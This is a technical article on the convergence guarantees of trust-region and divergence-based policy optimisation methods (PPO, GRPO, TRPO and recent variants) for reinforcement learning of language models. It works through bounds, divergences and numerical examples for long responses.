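# Convergence guarantees for trust-region and divergence-matching policy optimisation in language-model reinforcement learning

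## Policy optimisation for language models, divergences and the meaning of convergence

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scoring rule grades it, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The pretrained model they start from is called the base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes two main varieties. In one, the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. In the other, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for instance by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer.

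Most of the algorithms in use also control a divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Some limit how far a single update can move the model. Others specify a target distribution and minimise the model's divergence from it. Theorists have proved many results about both kinds, but mostly for fixed settings, and engineers change the settings during training. How useful a theorem is for a real training run depends on which divergence it concerns, how the algorithm uses that divergence, and what "converges" means in the theorem.

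### Generating, scoring and updating

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and so, by multiplying along the sequence, a probability π(y|x) to every complete response y. Seen this way the model is a policy, π. A reward r(x, y) grades the whole response, and the quantity to maximise is the expected reward:

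J(π) = E[r(x, y)], with x from the prompt distribution and y from π(·|x).

In each training iteration, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model or checking program scores them, and an optimiser updates the model's weights with one or more gradient steps. The policy that generated the batch is the rollout policy, μ. Ideally μ is the same as the policy being trained, π, but *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why they usually differ. Engineers often split one batch across several gradient steps, so the later steps use responses from an earlier version of the policy. The software used for fast text generation also does its arithmetic slightly differently from the training software.

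The simplest update rule is REINFORCE, which Williams introduced in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992). It follows the gradient

∇J(π) = E[(r(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y|x)].

Each step raises the log-probability of a sampled response in proportion to its reward minus a baseline b. The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the response. It leaves the average gradient unchanged, and a good choice makes individual samples less noisy. Williams proved that the average update never points in a direction that decreases expected reward. The proof does not give a safe step size or justify reusing a batch once the policy has changed.

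Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a practical answer to the reuse problem. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, correct for the gap between the two policies with the importance ratio ρ, the probability of a token under π divided by its probability under μ, and they clip that ratio:

L = E[min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ)].

Here Aₜ is the advantage of token t, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than the policy's average from that point. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. For a token with positive advantage, the term stops growing once ρ passes 1 + ε, so its gradient vanishes. For a negative advantage, the same happens below 1 − ε. If ρ leaves the interval in the wrong direction, falling below it for a positive advantage or rising above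 it for a negative one, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the gradient remains.

Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability ratio past the boundary, but the ratio can still cross it. Tokens share the same weights, so updates for other tokens can carry the ratio past the boundary, and then no gradient pulls it back. Schulman and colleagues preferred clipping because it performed better in experiments. Across seven simulated robotics tasks, it reached an average normalised score of 0.82, against 0.74 for the best KL penalty and −0.39 with neither. Their policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, far smaller than a language model.

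PPO normally estimates advantages with a second network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without it. For each prompt the policy generates G responses, and every token of response i receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

The rest of the GRPO objective is PPO's clipped formula, averaged over the tokens of each response and then over the group, minus β times an estimate of the KL divergence from a reference policy (usually the model before reinforcement learning). If one response in a group of four is right and receives a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, its advantage is 1.73 and theirs is −0.58. If all four are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the group mean and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the gradient. The definition of GRPO varies between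 papers. Yao and colleagues omit the division by the standard deviation, which changes how easy and hard prompts are weighted.

*DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, β = 0.04, and a single update after each round of generation. The optimiser therefore takes its gradient while π still equals μ. Every ratio is then 1 and, apart from numerical mismatch, the clip never acts, so a theorem about clipping would not help explain that run.

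### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The most common divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL. For two distributions over the next token,

KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/μ(a)).

KL(π‖μ) and KL(μ‖π) generally differ. KL(π‖μ) is infinite if any token has positive probability under π but zero probability under μ, and KL(μ‖π) is infinite when the roles are reversed. Total variation, TV(π, μ) = ½ Σ |π(a) − μ(a)|, is symmetric and never exceeds 1. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that π and μ assign to the same set of tokens.

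All of these belong to one family. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, define an f-divergence by taking a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averaging it over the probability ratio. With ρ = π/μ, and as long as μ rules out no token that π uses,

D_f(π‖μ) = E_μ[f(ρ)].

Suppose that μ gives three tokens the probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and that an update changes them to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The ratios are 0.857, 1 and 3. With natural logarithms:

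| Divergence | f(ρ) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖μ) | ρ log ρ | 0.072 |
| KL(μ‖π) | −log ρ | 0.053 |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of ρ − 1 | 0.100 |
| Chi-squared | (ρ − 1)² | 0.214 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√ρ − 1)² | 0.031 |

Pinsker's inequality, TV(π, μ)² ≤ ½ KL(π‖μ), relates the two divergences that matter most for the theory. Since total variation is symmetric, the bound holds for either direction of KL. In the example, the left side is 0.010 and the right side is 0.036 or 0.026, depending on the direction. A limit on KL therefore also limits total variation. A limit on total variation does not limit KL, because moving one thousandth of the probability onto a token to which μ assigns zero probability gives a total variation of 0.001 and an infinite KL(π‖μ).

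For small steps, the choice of divergence hardly matters. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, use a Taylor expansion to show that all smooth f-divergences agree near ρ = 1 up to a constant factor. Half the chi-squared value therefore approximates both KL values when ρ is near 1. In this example, half the chi-squared value is 0.107, while the KL values are 0.072 and 0.053, because a ratio of 3 is too far from 1 for the approximation to be accurate.

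Total variation is half the average of |ρ − 1|, so PPO's clipping bounds a one-sample estimate of total variation, as Cai and colleagues put it. The example shows that this estimate can be misleading. The first and third tokens' probabilities each changed by exactly 0.10, but the first token's ratio is inside the interval from 0.8 to 1.2 and the third's is far outside it. Yao and colleagues give more extreme examples. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, even though almost no probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, 0.19 of the total probability has moved, but the ratio of 0.81 is still inside the interval.

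The KL divergence between two policies over whole responses is the sum of the token-level divergences along each response, averaged over responses. A fixed per-token limit therefore allows more total drift in longer responses.

### A limit on the update, or the loss itself

One job for a divergence is to fence in an update. The set of policies within a fixed divergence of the current one is a trust region. Schulman and colleagues describe the version in trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, as

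maximise E[ρₜAₜ] subject to E[KL(μ‖π)] ≤ δ.

Trust-region methods maximise a surrogate objective, which estimates the new policy's reward from the old policy's responses. This estimate is reliable only while the two policies stay close, and proofs of improvement depend on bounds on its error. The trust region is re-centred on the new policy after each update, so it does not limit how far the policy can eventually move from its starting point.

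Schulman and colleagues also tried replacing the constraint with a penalty β·KL. They found no single β that worked well across problems, or even throughout one problem, since the problem's characteristics change during learning. They therefore adjusted β after each update, halving it if the update moved the policy by less than two thirds of a target KL and doubling it if the update moved the policy by more than one and a half times the target.

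A divergence can also serve as the loss, which is then called a divergence-matching objective. Go and colleagues start from a target distribution q and minimise D_f(π‖q). The target might be the base model's distribution with every text that contains a curse word removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. Training should reduce this divergence from a positive value to zero, whereas in a trust region the divergence starts at zero and must not grow too much. All the divergences in the table have the same minimum if the network can represent q exactly, but otherwise the choice of divergence determines which approximation to q the training settles on.

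A KL penalty towards a reference policy π_ref looks like a fence. With a fixed reference it is really a divergence-matching objective in disguise, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain. The argument takes three lines for any one prompt:

1. Let q(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Then r = β log(q/π_ref) + β log Z.
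2. Hence E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β E_π[log(q/π_ref) − log(π/π_ref)] + β log Z.
3. The π_ref terms cancel, which leaves β log Z − β KL(π‖q).

Z does not depend on π, so the policy that maximises the left side also minimises KL(π‖q). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) traces this derivation to older work on control as inference, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity in one line. The derivation contains two KL divergences that are easy to confuse. The penalty compares π with the reference and usually grows during training, while the divergence in line 3 compares π with the reweighted target and should shrink.

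Suppose the reference policy has the earlier probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and only the third token earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the target probabilities are 0.53, 0.19 and 0.28. A policy that matches this target exactly has an expected reward of 0.28, although 1 is attainable. With β = 0.1, the third token's probability rises to 0.999. A policy that optimises the penalised objective can therefore have an expected reward far below the maximum, and the size of the gap depends on β.

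Korbak and colleagues conclude from the equivalence that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses, and they regard this collapse as a flaw in the objective itself. Their argument is reasonable for open-ended text but less persuasive for a maths problem, where a policy that always gave the same correct answer would be fine. They concede in a footnote that one can make the same argument for translation and summarisation.

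The identity requires β and π_ref to be fixed. If engineers change β or replace the reference with the most recent policy (a reference reset), line 3 still holds, but with a different distribution q.

### Four things a convergence proof can promise

People use "converges" for four different guarantees. Monotonic improvement means that no update lowers J. Convergence to a stationary point means that the gradient tends to zero. Global convergence means that J approaches its best attainable value, J_max. The fourth guarantee, and the only one about a run of finite length, is a bound on the samples and gradient steps needed to come within a given distance of J_max.

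Two possible responses are enough to separate them. Let response a earn 1 and response b earn 0, and let the policy choose a with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its only parameter. Then J = p, and the slope of J with respect to θ is p(1 − p). Start at θ = 0, where p = 0.5, and apply exact gradient ascent with step size αₜ:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αₜ pₜ(1 − pₜ).

The slope is always positive, so θ and J rise at every step whatever the step sizes are. If the step size starts at 1 and halves each time, the step sizes add up to 2. The slope never exceeds ¼, so θ can never exceed ½ and J can never exceed 0.622. The first few values of J are 0.500, 0.562, 0.592, 0.607 and 0.614, and the limit is about 0.621. Improvement is strictly monotonic, yet training stalls well short of 1. This would look like convergence on a plot, but the slope at the limit is still 0.235, so the limit is not a stationary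 point.

| Step size at t = 0, 1, 2, … | Limit of J | Steps until J reaches 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2ᵗ | 0.621 | never |
| 1/(t + 1) | 1 | more than 10⁴⁶ |
| 1 | 1 | a little over 100 |

The step sizes must add up to about 108 before J reaches 0.99. With step sizes of 1/(t + 1), global convergence is provable because their sum grows without limit, but the sum grows too slowly for the guarantee to be useful in practice.

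A shrinking trust region produces the same stall. With two responses, the change in p in one update equals the total variation between the old and new policies, which Pinsker's inequality caps at √(δ/2) for a KL radius δ. If the radius starts at 0.02 and falls to a quarter of its value after each update, the caps are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, with a sum of 0.2. If J starts at 0.5, it cannot exceed 0.7, however well the optimiser solves each constrained problem.

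A nearly stationary policy can also be far from optimal. At p = 0.001 the slope is about 0.001, so the policy is nearly stationary and nearly as bad as possible. In this example the shortfall 1 − p is exactly the slope divided by p. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generalises this to an upper bound on the shortfall, which is a constant times the size of the gradient times the largest ratio of an optimal policy's probabilities to the current policy's. A small gradient therefore indicates a near-optimal policy only if the policy still produces good responses reasonably often.

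They therefore tie the bounds on samples and gradient steps to the base model's response coverage, which is the average over prompts of one divided by the model's probability of producing an optimal response. Smaller coverage is better. Both the number of samples and the number of gradient steps must grow no faster than a polynomial in that coverage, the complexity of the policy class and the inverse of the permitted error. REINFORCE can fail this requirement. In a case they construct, it needs exponentially many steps despite having exact gradients, a constant learning rate, a good base model and a steadily rising reward.

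A schedule is any rule by which a training setting changes over time, fixed in advance or reacting to the run. It can change:

- the learning rate
- the clipping range ε or the trust-region radius δ
- the number of updates between one round of generation and the next
- the penalty strength β
- the reference policy
- the mix of prompts
- the maximum response length

These changes affect a proof in different ways. Changing the learning rate, the clipping range or the amount of reuse alters the path of optimisation but not the best policy. A new β or reference changes the target q. A new mix of prompts or length limit changes J itself, as does retraining the reward model partway through, which *DeepSeekMath* does in its iterative version of GRPO. In 1992, Williams ruled out changes to J by assuming that inputs and rewards come from stationary distributions. Without that assumption, the expected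 reward for given weights may depend on time, so a direction that increases it at one step may not increase it at the next.

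## Proofs that each update improves the policy

Trust regions are meant to ensure monotonic improvement. The proofs start with an exact formula for J(π) − J(μ), the difference in performance between the new policy π and the rollout policy μ. They then replace the one part of the formula that cannot be estimated from μ's responses, and bound the resulting error.

### The performance difference identity

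Call the prompt together with the tokens generated so far the context, c. Let V(c) be the expected reward if μ completes the response from that context. The advantage of a token is the change in V that it brings about:

A(c, a) = V(c followed by a) − V(c).

Take any response of T tokens and add up the advantages of its tokens. Every intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. All that remains is the V of the finished response, which is its reward, minus the V of the bare prompt:

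A(c₁, y₁) + … + A(c_T, y_T) = r(x, y) − V(x).

This holds whichever policy wrote the response. Averaging over responses from π turns the right side into J(π) − J(μ), and so

J(π) − J(μ) = E_π[Σₜ A(cₜ, yₜ)].

The identity goes back to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Their version has rewards at every step and a discount γ slightly below 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. The same terms cancel.

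If π's tokens have a positive advantage on average, J rises. The trouble is that the average runs over the contexts that π visits, and the batch contains only contexts that μ visited. The surrogate objective accepts μ's contexts and corrects only the choice of the next token, using the importance ratio ρ:

L(π) = E_μ[Σₜ ρₜ A(cₜ, yₜ)].

When π = μ, L is zero and its gradient equals the gradient of J, so for very small steps L closely approximates the change in J.

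A small example shows how the surrogate can be wrong for larger updates. Suppose that a response has two tokens, each either *a* or *b*, and earns a reward of 1 if exactly one of them is *a*. Each policy chooses *a* with the same probability x at both positions, so its expected reward is J = 2x(1 − x). The rollout policy has x = 0.1 and J = 0.18, and the new policy has x = 0.3 and J = 0.42. The new policy's first token has an expected advantage of 0.16. Its second token has an expected advantage of −0.20 after *a* and +0.20 after *b*. The new policy reaches those two contexts with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, so the second token contributes 0.08 and the true gain is 0.24. The surrogate uses the old probabilities, 0.1 and 0.9, so the second token contributes 0.16 and the estimated gain is 0.32. The surrogate overstates the gain because it does not account for the new policy starting with *a*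 more often, which makes a second *a* more likely to lose the reward.

### The TRPO bound

Kakade and Langford bounded this error for updates in which the new policy follows the old one with probability 1 − α at each step and another policy that appears better with probability α. Let 𝔸 be the expected advantage of that other policy in the states the old one visits, and let R be the largest possible reward. With values normalised to lie between 0 and R, choosing α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/(8R). This step size is proportional to 𝔸, so it shrinks as there is less improvement left to make.

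Neural networks do not lend themselves to mixing of this sort. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any two policies. Let α now be the largest total variation between μ and π in any state, and A_max the largest absolute advantage. Then

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L(π) − [4γA_max/(1 − γ)²] α².

One of their two proofs lets the policies run side by side:

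1. Two distributions whose total variation is at most α can share a random draw in such a way that they pick the same action with probability at least 1 − α.
2. In every state μ's own average advantage is zero, so π gains or loses only when the two pick differently. Its expected advantage is therefore at most 2αA_max in size.
3. Until the first disagreement both policies are in the same state, and the surrogate makes no error. The chance of a disagreement before step t is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, so the error at step t is at most 4αA_max(1 − (1 − α)ᵗ).
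4. Multiplying by γᵗ and summing over all steps gives at most the penalty in the theorem.

An error occurs only if the new policy disagrees with μ twice, first to reach a state that μ would not have reached and then to act differently there. This is why the penalty contains α² and why small steps are much safer than large ones.

The inequality is true for every pair of policies, but it guarantees improvement only if the surrogate gain exceeds the penalty. For responses of two tokens without a discount, the matching penalty is 4α² (a derivation for any length follows below). Starting from x = 0.1:

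| New x | α | Surrogate gain | Penalty | Guaranteed change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.16 | +0.16 | +0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | +0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 1.44 | −0.48 | +0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.44 | 3.24 | −1.80 | −0.18 |

At x = 1, the surrogate predicts a gain larger than the whole range of the reward, but J falls to zero. At x = 0.7, the update increases J, but the bound does not guarantee the increase.

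Maximising the surrogate gain minus the penalty at each update therefore guarantees that J does not fall. This objective is zero at the current policy μ, so its maximum is at least zero. In the example, this rule takes x from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.4, 0.45 and so on. Each update halves the distance to 0.5, the best value for this class of policies.

A trust region with a fixed radius lacks this guarantee. Suppose each update moves x by the full permitted 0.2 in whichever direction raises the surrogate. Starting from 0.15, x moves to 0.35, then 0.55, then back to 0.35, and J alternates between 0.455 and 0.495 forever. The guarantee holds only if the radius shrinks along with the available gain.

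The argument treats each update separately, so the radius or penalty can safely change between updates, but the objective J must stay the same. If engineers change the mix of prompts between updates, every update can meet its own improvement condition while the reward on any fixed set of prompts goes down.

Schulman and colleagues ran an approximation of the guaranteed algorithm. They replaced the theoretical penalty with a limit on KL because the penalty would make the steps very small. Limiting KL in every state was also impractical, so they limited the average KL over visited states.

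The experiments in "Trust Region Policy Optimization" allowed much larger updates than the theorem covers. They used γ = 0.99, so the surrogate gain is at most 200αA_max and the penalty is 39,600α²A_max. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee improvement for any update with a total variation α above about 0.005, whereas the KL limit of 0.01 allows 0.07 even if every state is exactly at the limit. The algorithm still tended to improve steadily on simulated robots and Atari games, with policies of 364 to 33,500 parameters. This was partly because of a line search, which shortens a step until the surrogate improves and the KL limit holds. Without it, occasional large steps caused a "catastrophic degradation of performance".

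### Averages instead of maxima

Two years later theory caught up with the average that TRPO was already using. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted robots to respect cost limits while they were still learning, and for that they needed a bound that they could estimate from samples. They proved that the distributions of states visited by two policies differ by no more than a constant times the average total variation between the policies. It follows that

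J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L(π) − [2γA_π/(1 − γ)²] · (average total variation over μ's states),

where A_π is the largest expected advantage, in absolute size, that π has in any state. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, a forerunner from 2016, had already used an average divergence to bound TRPO's worst case.

The average replaces only one of the two maxima in the TRPO bound. The other, A_π, is still a maximum over states and cannot be determined from a sample. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation is at most the square root of half the average KL, so the result applies to TRPO as used in practice.

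What it gives TRPO is a limit on the damage. Standing still is always permitted and has a surrogate gain of zero, so the best policy in the trust region has a surrogate gain of at least zero. Subtracting the penalty leaves

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ −√(2δ) γA_π/(1 − γ)².

The right side is negative, so J may drop, by up to 1,400 times A_π when γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. Achiam and colleagues also describe an update with a penalty on the square root of KL that never lowers J. Like TRPO, they then replace the penalty with a trust region to allow larger steps, because the penalty is steep when γ is close to 1.

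### What clipping leaves unenforced

PPO departs further from the theorem. The theorem's α is a maximum over all contexts, but clipping applies only to sampled tokens in sampled contexts, and it does not reliably keep even their probability ratios inside the clipping interval. The clipped objective also does not compare the surrogate gain with the theorem's penalty, and the interval from 0.8 to 1.2 is the same whether that gain is large or close to zero.

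Better enforcement alone would not help. If clipping kept the ratio of every token in every context between 0.8 and 1.2, α would be at most half of 0.2, or 0.1. With γ = 0.99, an update with α = 0.1 would have a penalty of 396A_max and a surrogate gain of at most 20A_max.

Reusing a batch also weakens the guarantee, because the theorem compares π with the policy that generated the data. If engineers take eight gradient steps on one batch, a valid certificate for the eighth policy means only that it is no worse than the policy that generated the data, and it might still be worse than the seventh.

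### Other f-divergences

In October 2026 Cai and colleagues extended the TRPO theorem from total variation to other f-divergences. They needed to know how small D_f can be for a given total variation V, and Vajda's inequality supplies the answer. Sort the tokens into those whose probability rose and those whose probability fell, and merge each group into a single outcome. Merging leaves V unchanged and, because f is convex, can only reduce D_f. The result is a pair of two-outcome distributions in which the rising group has probability β under μ and β + V under π. Hence

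D_f(π‖μ) ≥ min over β of [β f(1 + V/β) + (1 − β) f(1 − V/(1 − β))], with β between 0 and 1 − V.

The constant C_f is the smallest value, over all V, of the right side divided by V². It is the largest constant for which V² ≤ D_f/C_f holds for every pair of distributions, and it is at most 2f″(1), where f″(1) is the curvature of f at a ratio of 1. For KL, C_f = 2, which gives Pinsker's inequality. The table applies C_f to the earlier three-token example, whose squared total variation was 0.010.

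| Divergence | C_f | Upper limit on V² in the example |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖μ) | 2 | 0.036 |
| KL(μ‖π) | 2 | 0.026 |
| Chi-squared | 4 | 0.054 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1 | 0.031 |

Substituting the limit into the TRPO bound gives the new theorem:

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L(π) − [4γA_max/(C_f(1 − γ)²)] · (largest D_f in any state).

The proof replaces α² with a quantity at least as large, so the new bound cannot guarantee improvement for any update that the old one could not. It is useful because it translates a limit on chi-squared or Hellinger divergence into a limit on the surrogate's error. Cai and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently small limit on any f-divergence guarantees improvement. That is right if "sufficiently small" means small relative to the gain still available, rather than a fixed radius.

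The theorem supports a constrained problem: maximise L while keeping D_f at or below δ in every context. Cai and colleagues consider this too expensive for a language model. The algorithm that they run, Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization, clips the ratio of each sampled token when an estimate of the divergence exceeds δ. They try three estimates:

- f(ρ) for the sampled token alone, as in PPO
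- μ(a)f(ρ), the sampled token's own contribution to the divergence, which they call Atomic
- the divergence after merging all the other tokens into one outcome, which they call Binary

None of these enforces the constraint, even for contexts in the batch. For example, if an update changes the probabilities of four tokens from 0.25 each to 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, each probability changes by 0.20. Every token then passes the Binary test for total variation at the radius of 0.2 that Cai and colleagues use, but the total variation is 0.40. The Binary estimate never exceeds the true divergence because merging outcomes never increases D_f, which is also why Vajda's inequality holds. The KL version needs a further change because its generating function, −log ρ, is negative when ρ is above 1 and so sets no upper limit on the ratio in the single-token test. Cai and colleagues' KL interpretation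 of an existing clipping rule limits |log ρ| instead, which keeps the ratio between about 0.8 and 1.26.

The algorithm performed well in experiments. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each combination of four divergences and three estimates. KL with the Atomic estimate averaged 41.5 on four sets of competition maths problems and 59.7 on four coding benchmarks, compared with 27.7 and 52.4 for GRPO, which corresponds to total variation with the single-token estimate.

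Much of the improvement came from the estimate, which the theorem does not use. Starting from total variation with the single-token estimate, switching to the Binary estimate raised the maths average from 27.7 to 39.0, while switching to KL instead raised it to 34.6. Chi-squared with the single-token estimate scored exactly the same as total variation, because both rules amount to clipping between 0.8 and 1.2. The experiment is good evidence that it matters which tokens an algorithm clips, but it does not test the improvement theorem, since Cai and colleagues do not report whether any update met the theorem's condition.

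### Responses thousands of tokens long

Language-model training usually has no discount (γ = 1), which makes the factor 1/(1 − γ)² infinite (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derives a replacement for responses of limited length. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses how the error grows with response length, assuming rewards between 0 and 1 and at most T tokens. Let α again be the largest total variation between the two policies' next-token distributions in any context, and let δ be the largest KL(μ‖π).

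The classical bound takes four steps:

1. The surrogate's error at token t is the difference between π's expected advantage averaged over π's contexts and the same quantity averaged over μ's contexts. It is at most twice the largest expected advantage times the total variation between the two distributions of contexts.
2. The expected advantage is at most 2α in size, as in TRPO.
3. Each earlier token adds at most α to the distance between the distributions of contexts, so at token t that distance is at most (t − 1)α.
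4. Summing 4α²(t − 1) over all tokens gives 2T(T − 1)α². By Pinsker's inequality this is at most T(T − 1)δ.

One factor of T comes from the number of tokens at which an error can occur, and the other from the drift that has built up by each token. For T = 4,096 and δ = 0.0001, the bound is 4,096 × 4,095 × 0.0001 ≈ 1,677, while the largest possible reward is 1.

Li and colleagues improve the third step. KL adds up along a sequence, so the KL between the two distributions of contexts at token t is at most (t − 1)δ. They apply Pinsker's inequality once to that total, rather than separately at every token. This limits the total variation to √((t − 1)δ/2), so the drift now grows with the square root of t. Summing over tokens gives the Pinsker-Marginal bound, (4/3)T^(3/2)δ, which is 35.0 in the example.

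The Mixed bound uses D_seq, the KL divergence between whole responses, as an upper limit on the drift at every token. This gives 2T√(δD_seq), which is 8.2 when D_seq = 0.01. A total-variation version gives 4.1 when α = 0.005 and the total variation between whole responses is 0.05.

These last figures make the favourable assumption that D_seq is 0.01, which means that the average token's KL is about one fortieth of the maximum. If every token had the maximum KL of 0.0001, D_seq would be 0.41. The Mixed bound is linear in T only if D_seq stays constant as responses get longer. If every token has a KL of δ, D_seq = Tδ and the Mixed bound becomes 2T^(3/2)δ, which is worse than the Pinsker-Marginal bound.

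The next table gives each bound for 4,096 tokens and the per-token KL at which the bound would fall to 1. The last two rows assume that the whole-response divergences shrink in proportion to the per-token ones.

| Bound | Value at δ = 0.0001 | δ at which the bound equals 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1,677 | 0.00000006 |
| Mixed, all tokens drifting equally | 52.4 | 0.0000019 |
| Pinsker-Marginal | 35.0 | 0.0000029 |
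| Mixed, D_seq = 0.01 | 8.2 | 0.000012 |
| Mixed, in total variation | 4.1 | 0.000024 |

At a per-token KL of 0.0001, the classical bound is below 1 only for responses of up to 100 tokens, and the Pinsker-Marginal bound only for those of up to about 380.

A bound of 1 is still of little use, because the surrogate gain has to exceed it. A run that raises accuracy by 40 percentage points over 400 updates gains an average of 0.001 per update. To certify a surrogate gain of that size, δ would have to be below 6 × 10⁻¹¹ under the classical bound and below 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the Pinsker-Marginal one. Cai and colleagues allowed 20,000 tokens per response in their experiments and set the KL radius at about 0.22. If tokens drifted that far, T(T − 1)δ would be about 88 million.

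A much simpler bound is that, with rewards between 0 and 1, J cannot change by more than the total variation between the old and new policies' distributions over whole responses. The figure of 4.1 assumes that this total variation is 0.05, so J cannot fall by more than 0.05, whatever the surrogate's value. The simple bound can never certify an improvement, which is the purpose of the longer derivations. But for the Mixed bound to certify an improvement here, the surrogate gain would have to exceed 4.1, when the update cannot change J by more than 0.05.

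If a schedule raises the maximum length from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the classical bound grows by a factor of 16 and the Pinsker-Marginal bound by a factor of 8. A trust region that was small enough before the change would have to shrink by the same factor as the bound being used.

Li and colleagues' last bound, the Adaptive one, starts from a different exact formula, which *Stale but Stable*, a 2026 paper on asynchronous training, also derives. The probability ratio of a whole response is the product of its token ratios, and

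ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_T − 1 = Σₜ (ρₜ − 1)ρₜ₊₁…ρ_T.

The surrogate leaves out the product of later ratios, so a policy change at an early token causes more error than one at a late token, because more tokens follow it. The Adaptive bound multiplies the average total variation at each position by a limit on the drift at later positions. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns this into a training rule that sets stricter limits on early tokens and a budget for the drift accumulated over a prefix. *EPIC* (2026) also clips prefixes instead of single tokens.

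### Why token clipping cannot control the maximum

Every useful bound contains the largest divergence in any context. Qi and colleagues give a bound that needs only average divergences, with a penalty of four times the summed total variation along a response. For rewards between 0 and 1, however, the surrogate gain is never more than the summed total variation, so this bound can never guarantee an improvement.

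The average KL cannot replace the maximum either, as Li and colleagues show in a short proof. Suppose that the two policies agree everywhere except in one context, which occurs with probability p and where the KL is 1. The average KL over responses is then p, which can be arbitrarily small, while the maximum remains 1. The same example shows a weakness in the bounds, because the maximum can be large even when p is tiny and the policies' expected rewards can differ by at most p.

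Token-level clipping does not control the maximum distance between the two policies because it determines which terms enter the gradient but does not change the distance that already exists. Numerical differences between the generation and training software can add to that distance. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. The numerical differences can cause the router to select different subnetworks for the same token in training than in generation, and the token's probability may then change sharply.

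If the ratio is far above the clipping range and the advantage is negative, PPO uses the unclipped term and the gradient can be enormous. For example, a token with probability 0.001 in generation and 0.9 in training has a ratio of 900. Li and colleagues use this example but swap the two probabilities, which would give a ratio of about 1/900. Dropping such tokens from the loss prevents the enormous gradient, but the two policies remain as far apart as before and the theorem still does not apply.

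### What masking whole responses can certify

Trust Region Masking, which Li and colleagues propose, discards a whole response if the KL at any position exceeds δ. The generation program stores its full next-token distributions and the training program computes its own, so the algorithm can calculate the exact KL at every position. Discarded responses contribute zero to the gradient, but the algorithm still divides by the full batch size.

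Li and colleagues claim "the first non-vacuous monotonic improvement guarantees" for long responses in the preprint's abstract. The theorem requires the KL to be at most δ in every context that can occur, including those that the batch does not contain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if this condition holds, every response passes and masking does nothing. If it fails, the error bound does not apply, and the masked surrogate can differ greatly from the full one even when rejections are rare. In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, they make the more modest claim that the method "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds".

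They suggest using the acceptance rate as a test of the condition, and recommend keeping it above 70%. The condition concerns a maximum over all contexts, so strictly, a single rejection shows that it is false, but a sample with no rejections cannot prove that it holds. A violation that occurs in a fraction p of responses goes undetected in a sample of N responses with probability (1 − p)^N. If all 512 responses in a batch pass, a violation rate of up to 0.6% is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence.

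Longer responses are also more likely to fail the test. If each token has the same chance of exceeding δ and 70% of responses with 4,096 tokens pass, only 24% of responses with 16,384 tokens will. Li and colleagues describe variants that avoid most of this bias by scoring a response on an average over its tokens, but these variants have a weaker link to the theorem.

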